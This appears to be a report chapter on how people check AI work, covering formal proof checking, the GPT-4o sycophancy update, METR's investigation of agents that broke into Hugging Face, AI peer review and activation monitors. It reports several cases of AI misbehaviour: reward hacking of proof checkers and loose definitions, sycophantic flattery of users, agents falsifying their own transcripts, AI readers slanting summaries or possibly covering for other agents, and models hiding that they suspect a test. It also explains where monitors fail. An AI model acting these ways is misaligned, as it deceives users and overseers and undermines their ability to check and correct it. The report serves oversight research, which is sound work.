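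Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, while Anthropic's released version scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 was only two points behind its student on an index of general ability (156 to 158), so the result shows little about supervision across a large gap in ability. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings cover only failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

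The reply therefore works for research with an answer key. Using the resulting methods on research without one is itself easy-to-hard generalization. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't measure such generalization directly if they can't evaluate the harder task.

### When there is no answer key

Without correct labels, a developer can't train the ceiling model or calculate the performance gap recovered. The developer can still measure how well the student matches people's labels, but that can be misleading. Suppose people label 1,000 claims as true or false and get 850 right. The table compares a model that always reports the truth with one that predicts what people will say.

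| What the model does | Agrees with people's labels | Is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the truth | 85% | 100% |
| Predicts what people will say | 100% | 85% |

A developer who sees only how well each model agrees with people would choose the wrong model. Rewarding the student for trusting its own answers might help, but when the student disagreed with people, the developer couldn't tell whether it was correcting their mistakes or making new ones. Labels on easy problems wouldn't help the developer choose either, because people get those right and both models would give the same answers.

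Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing methods on research that people finished after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know results the model can't have read. Such tests could expose a method that fails, but they cover only questions that people managed to answer. For other questions, the truth may come out later, as when a new experiment overturns an accepted theory. Waiting is little help in deciding whether a powerful system is safe to release, because the evidence of a mistake might be the harm the system does.

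## Mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

A complete mathematical proof contains everything needed to check it, whereas on most other tasks it is hard to tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one without an answer key. In 2026, AI systems settled problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Mathematicians verified some of the results with a short calculation, others by reading the proof, and the longest proofs with a computer program.

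### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a casual social media post that the conjecture is false, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. He had used the company's model Claude Fable to find a map that turns (*x*, *y*, *z*) into (*u*, *v*, *w*) as follows:

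$$\begin{aligned}
u &= (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\
v &= y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)\\
w &= 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z
\end{aligned}$$

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere. Yet the points (0, 2, −16) and (1, −1, 5) both go to (0, 2, 0), so no map can undo it. Anyone can confirm where the two points go by substituting the numbers. Confirming the determinant takes a page or two of calculus, or a few lines of code like those in Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution*.

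The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Finding it is the kind of problem that NP describes, with a short answer that is hard to find but easy to check.

Most of the year's results are not counterexamples. In October, OpenAI released work on 372 open problems, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted only 78 counterexamples among them. The rest were mainly general proofs, which a person or a computer has to follow from beginning to end.

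### Proofs that experts read

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's May article *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Experts had tried to settle the question since 1946, so their verification is good evidence that people can check work they couldn't have done themselves. On June 26, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete formal version of the proof, checked by computer, according to a mathematician quoted on skybrian-links.

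Expert readers also miss errors in proofs. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. Two mathematicians posted a proof in 2019, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had helped pose the conjecture, wrote about it in a blog post, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. He later updated the post to report that the mathematicians had retracted the proof after a third mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one step.

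In 2026, an AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) ran the system on an unreleased Anthropic model, and PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) announced the result with a complete computer-checkable version of the proof. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because a computer had checked it and other experts had gone through it and understood it.

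Four of those experts, at MIT and Stanford, explained the proof for other researchers in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They say they used Anthropic's public models while working on the paper. A model from the same company found the proof, so the models might share blind spots. That would be a concern if the experts' reading had been the only check, but the computer check doesn't depend on the models' judgment.

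### How a proof checker works

Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. A proof is a list of statements in which each one is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements by a fixed rule. If the list already contains "A" and "if A, then B", the next line may be "B". For example:

1. 6 is even.
2. If 6 is even, then 6 × 7 is even.
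3. 6 × 7 is even.

A program can confirm that the third line follows by comparing symbols, without any idea of what "even" means.

Lean works on a similar principle, though its rules are more elaborate. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean's language, and a program called the kernel checks every step. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It makes no difference who wrote the proof, and the tricks that models learn to convince a judge, such as confident wording and invented citations, have no effect on the kernel.

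Lean's kernel also checks every step of a proof, so it routinely handles arguments that fail if any one of their 1,024 steps is wrong. Such arguments are difficult for debate because random checks are of little use on them.

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Thakker (2026) reports in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* that verifying it in Lean took another 17 hours, compared with a historical rate of about 40 hours to formalize one textbook page.

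Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof Alpöge obtained with Anthropic models in November is 17.4 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line per second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish it. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to work out the ideas for themselves.

Even running the checker can be hard for an outsider. Anthropic asked a mathematician who blogs about Lean to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He recalls in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that his own computer ran out of memory. He could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer because AI-generated code could in theory delete his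 files.

The kernel can have bugs too. Aaronson writes that past bugs allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining problems to prove something false. Training against Lean gives a system an incentive to find them, because a false proof that passes earns the same reward as a real one. This would be ordinary reward hacking, exploiting errors in a program rather than in a person's judgment.

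However, a bug in a checker is much easier to deal with than a blind spot in a human judge, because programmers can fix it for everyone at once and then rerun all the old proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that people can export a proof and check it with separate software. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, repeated the check of that counterexample in Isabelle, a different proof checker, so a false result would have to get past two programs with different code. By November 20, according to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, though several without one had failed.

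### Proving the wrong theorem

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is what people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a plausible attempt to write this in Lean, which amounts to

$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

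A Lean statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that covers all the natural numbers is false, because Lean's ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of the statement would pass, but an AI system could prove its negation using the zeros and then announce that it had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean would accept that proof, and every step would be correct.

A bad definition can also make a hard statement easy to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a formal version mistakenly defines a prime as any odd number. If *n* is even, then 1 and *n* − 1 both count as primes and add up to *n*, so the formal version can be proved in one line.

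So people still have to read the statement and every definition behind it. For Fermat's theorem, they only have to read a line or two, and any mathematician who knows Lean would notice the problem with 0. Other statements depend on definitions that Lean's main library, Mathlib, doesn't yet contain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to Xena, the file with the statement uses more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, and about 5,600 of those contain the definitions that matter. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully.

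He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense if the likely mistakes would make the theorem false. If the formal list left out a group, for instance, no proof could succeed. But a proof doesn't protect against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example, and a system rewarded for finishing proofs would benefit from that kind of mistake.

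Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper does. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming that there are infinitely many spaces that have the same overall shape as a four-dimensional sphere but differ from it when mathematicians do calculus on them. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the proof Lean accepted covers only one of these spaces. One example is enough to disprove the conjecture that no such space exists, but a reader who knows only that "Lean checked it" could easily think Lean checked all six papers.

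### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on the 372 problems, and it withdrew three the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. Fourteen more manuscripts needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at the frontier.

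About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but the code covers only one of the conjecture's corollaries. OpenAI had not promised more than this. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to Xena, nobody had yet done this systematically, though there was no reason to expect the checks to fail.

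That leaves roughly 400 manuscripts with no code. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each one, the job would take about eight years of full-time work. OpenAI's model had spent an average of three hours on each result. Three withdrawals are therefore weak evidence of how many of the papers are wrong, since a day was not enough time for anyone to read most of them.

Mathematicians disagree about what this imbalance means. Roman Sauer, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), was stunned to recognize a favorite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read, criticize and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now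 argue that a flood of unread proofs will exhaust the limited attention this process needs.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, postdoctoral researcher Benjamin Friedman says he believes results verified in Lean, but that his belief is basically an appeal to authority. He won't say he knows they are true until he has studied them himself.

DeMillo and Lipton are right about manuscripts without code, which take up experts' attention whether or not they are correct. Their argument is weaker for manuscripts with code. Mathematicians come to understand a theorem by reading, and Aaronson gives good reasons to value that understanding in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), including that people who understand the new ideas could put them to further use. But people can have excellent grounds to believe a theorem before anyone understands why it is true.

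The burden of checking could also shift to whoever posts the paper. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. Formal proofs would still need careful definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage. If a definition in a shared library is wrong, every theorem that uses it may mean something other than people think.

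### Proofs about software

Outside mathematics, the same method is most promising for checking programs. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every possible input. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated the compression program zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude used the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries to prove that they have certain security properties. The work also uncovered bugs that people had missed for years.

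This kind of checking is limited to properties that someone can write down. Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from rules specific to one program. Memory safety is universal, so experts can define it once and check it everywhere. "Every voter can vote only once" applies to one kind of program, and somebody has to think of it and state it precisely.

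Even a simple rule can leave out the purpose of a program. For example, a natural requirement for compression software is that unpacking a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged meets this requirement without saving any space.

Many rules are never written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) examines bugs that break the implicit rules of how a program should work. These bugs rarely cause the crashes and other failures that automated tools detect, and a proof won't find them either unless someone has written down the rule they break.

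Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic developer had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish whether the code is correct. The proof is about a model of the program, and the model may leave out something the real program does. As proofs become easier to produce, they argue, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology, but isn't reassured just by hearing that a system has been formally verified, because people mean such different things by it.

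### Why the method doesn't extend to advice

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to stop taking a medicine that makes them tired. The table compares its answer with a theorem and a program.

| | Theorem | Program | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people state exactly what they want? | Usually | Only the rules they think of | No |
| Can a checker confirm each step on its own? | Yes | Yes, within a model of the program | Only some facts and calculations |
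| Does success depend on what happens later? | No | Partly, on the hardware and how people use it | Yes, on the patient's health over months |

A computer can check whether a proof is correct, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's preferences or behavior. Software can also check that a suggested dose of medicine is below the legal maximum, but not whether the advice is good, because that depends on how the patient weighs tiredness against the risk of getting sicker, and on whether they will follow the advice. A proof can also be checked without a long wait, whereas the coating on a steel bridge has to last forty winters before people know that it works.

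Judging whether an output is harmful raises the same difficulties. A developer could write a formal definition of "harmful" and require a proof that each output falls outside it, but people would still have to decide whether the definition was right. Mathematicians can agree on how to fix a bad definition of a prime number because they already agree on which numbers are prime, but people have no such agreement about harm. An AI system that had to meet this requirement would also be rewarded for finding harms the definition left out.

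## How developers and investigators check AI work in practice

A computer can check a formal proof, but companies check most other AI work with user ratings, tests, monitoring software and employees' judgment. Company reports and outside investigations are good evidence of what people routinely do and what goes wrong. They are weaker evidence of causes, because companies often change several things at once and rarely test what happens when one change is left out.

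### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 2025).

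OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favor answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

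This can happen even if the signals stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals.

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for the honest answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

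In this invented example, training favors flattery once user ratings count for more than 40 percent. In the real update, the thumbs-up signal probably contributed to the flattery, but how much is unknown. The update also changed the model's use of memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report any test that removed one change at a time.

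OpenAI's automated test results looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial had much the same bias as the new reward signal. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

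The problem was clear two days after the release, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early.

People can recognize flattery, and some testers had sensed that something was wrong. The failure came from how OpenAI collected and weighed human judgments on a task well within human ability. A subtle mistake in a chemistry answer might have escaped both testers and users. In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), about 75 percent of those asked said they checked AI output at least some of the time. Comparing an answer with another website can expose a false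 fact, but not a habit of agreeing with everyone.

### Which oversight methods developers use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) write in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. These protocols are methods such as debate, which researchers have tested in limited settings.

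The 2026 documents described in earlier sections are consistent with this claim. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes crowd workers choosing between outputs, and Google DeepMind's debate training was a research experiment. The closest thing to an exception is DeepSeekMath-V2, which its developers trained with a chain of AI checkers in 2025, but it is a specialized mathematics model. The claim also depends on a narrow definition of scalable oversight. If the term covers any use of AI to supply ratings, it includes RLAIF, which has become common. Companies publish few details of their training, so a lab could be using debate without anyone outside knowing.

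Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. A person can approve a result without understanding it. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

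AI systems also do some of the checking. OpenAI now runs software that monitors its models' written reasoning and alerts security staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the current monitor, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is OpenAI's own estimate, made after the event, so it is weak evidence of how well the monitor works on new problems.

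Outsiders can't see how carefully people at the labs review code, so Bodkin and colleagues studied public AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code the median regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of the earlier rate on changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent on other changes. If these figures are comparable, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, on nearly three times as much code.

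The share of changes that got any human review held up better, staying near 80 percent for changes with no sign of AI use. For accounts that submitted at least 300 changes in a quarter, it fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent counting only projects that were active throughout. Fewer comments don't always mean less careful reading, since AI tools may fix obvious problems before a person looks. Private labs may work differently from public projects. But the pattern fits Shlegeris's prediction that people will lack the time to check AI work before they lack the ability.

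### Asking staff to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. An independent auditor picks a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model trains. The team then has to explain the work on short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, much like a doctoral thesis defense. Team members may use AI to find and display files but must answer questions themselves.

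For each important aspect of the work, at least one person must be able to answer questions about it. The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, the code's behavior and the research process, and to know the results well. It doesn't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because no one in the industry knows.

If the team fails an audit, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team shows that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the team's department loses permission to release systems and must withdraw affected ones. Companies may not punish individuals for a failed audit, which gives staff less reason to bluff.

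If a quarter of a company's contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 percent would fail, that chance drops to 58 percent, and raising it to 99 percent takes 90 audits. A modest program could therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding but could easily miss one team that no longer understands its own work. Bodkin and colleagues suggest also auditing contributions that show warning signs, such as little human review.

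No lab has tried the audits yet. Auditors who depend on a lab for money or access may hesitate to fail it, and labs competing with each other may weaken the rules. A team can also understand its method and still be wrong, or explain a program clearly without knowing it contains a backdoor.

The audits also don't help people judge work that is beyond them. If an AI system invented a training method that nobody at the company could follow, the team would fail the audit and the work would stop. Bodkin and colleagues want this to happen until someone can make a strong case that AI review is safe enough without human understanding. Companies would therefore have to set aside some good work. In mathematics, the same rule would delay a computer-checked proof until somebody understood it.

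### AI agents that read 1,300 transcripts

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident with help from Redwood Research. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. Even if each transcript were one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

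The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. METR called these AI readers often unreliable. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. The investigators used several methods to check it:

- **Reading passages themselves.** They read parts of many transcripts, but the AI readers had usually chosen which parts.
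- **Tracing messages.** They took 100 random messages that the agents had exchanged and had an AI reader search for the source of each one. It found the exact action that sent 93 of them and a likely sender for six more.
- **Comparing times with OpenAI's records.** Of 20 times they checked, the 10 taken directly from transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the 10 estimated ones were within a few minutes.

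METR had already found a serious gap in the transcripts when it tried to trace messages to their senders. OpenAI at first supplied only about 285 transcripts, and METR could find the senders of just three of 15 messages about the attack. METR reported that most of the relevant activity was probably missing, and OpenAI later supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. OpenAI's own search of the first set found the senders of six of the 15 messages. The set was incomplete, as METR had said, but the AI reader had also missed half of the senders that OpenAI found in it.

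The investigators caught other errors late. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A search for deception missed cases in which agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A later search for this tampering found at least 96 cases. The investigators ran 12 of these searches across all the transcripts but didn't have time to read much of the analysis from three of them.

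METR also suspected that the readers' summaries were slanted. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it described a deceptive act without making the deception clear. Having a second reader, running the same model, review the case did not correct this. It replied that the first reader may have made the behavior sound too concerning.

The readers might even have lied to cover for the agents in the incident, about 5 percent of which were also running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign of this, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

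The investigators' best checks covered questions with definite answers, such as who sent a message and when. They had no similar way to test a summary of an agent's motives. METR thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. But nobody had that time, so the investigators would have learned far less without AI readers.

### Errors planted in psychology papers

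Researchers can measure what AI readers miss by planting known errors in a document, as Leike suggested for testing judges. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers. Some errors changed the text, and others removed information that a reader would need to judge the study. General AI models and two commercial services, Refine.ink and Reviewer3, reviewed the papers. The table shows some of the results.

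| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Comments made |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |
| All 11 systems together | 93 | 3,641 |

Adding different systems uncovered more errors, but running the same model three times did not. This fits the earlier evidence on judges that make the same mistakes.

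The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the authors measured many things and published only the results they liked. A careful reviewer would have asked about this. The human judges in Ought's experiment with film reviews were also weak at noticing omissions.

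Litvak did not measure false alarms. The original papers already had flaws, so a comment that matched no planted error could be correct or invented. Someone using all 11 systems would have to sort through an average of 364 comments per paper, including repeats. A person could therefore reach the 93 percent figure only by recognizing every good comment, which is hard without knowing the field.

The scores are approximate. Litvak used an AI model to match comments to planted errors and checked only a few of its results. He also discarded his first set of errors because they were too easy for the models, so the scores depend partly on how hard he made the test. Nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, and newer ones may do better. Another group planted errors in papers from eight subject areas and got a similar result,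 with its best system finding 71.6 percent.

### Reading a model's internal activity

METR's investigators worked mostly from what the agents had written, although some agents had falsified parts of the record. Henry points out that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the main model's internal activity. OpenAI had restricted access to that model after the incident, so METR couldn't ask it questions.

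Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The British government's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

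As a model works, it represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic has developed a tool that translates these into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training makes the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative.

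Anthropic used the tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A person who read only the model's answers would have missed these cases, which matter because a model may behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the tool's findings with other methods.

They needed that confirmation because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. The two copies could learn to pass information through a false sentence, as long as the second copy can use it. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* notes that the descriptions can contain false claims, and recommends independently confirming even repeated themes before relying on them in an audit. It also warns against rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions,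 because the model might learn to satisfy the reader. This would be another form of reward hacking, in which the judge reads the model's internal activity instead of its answers.

In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that as written reasoning becomes weaker evidence, it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.
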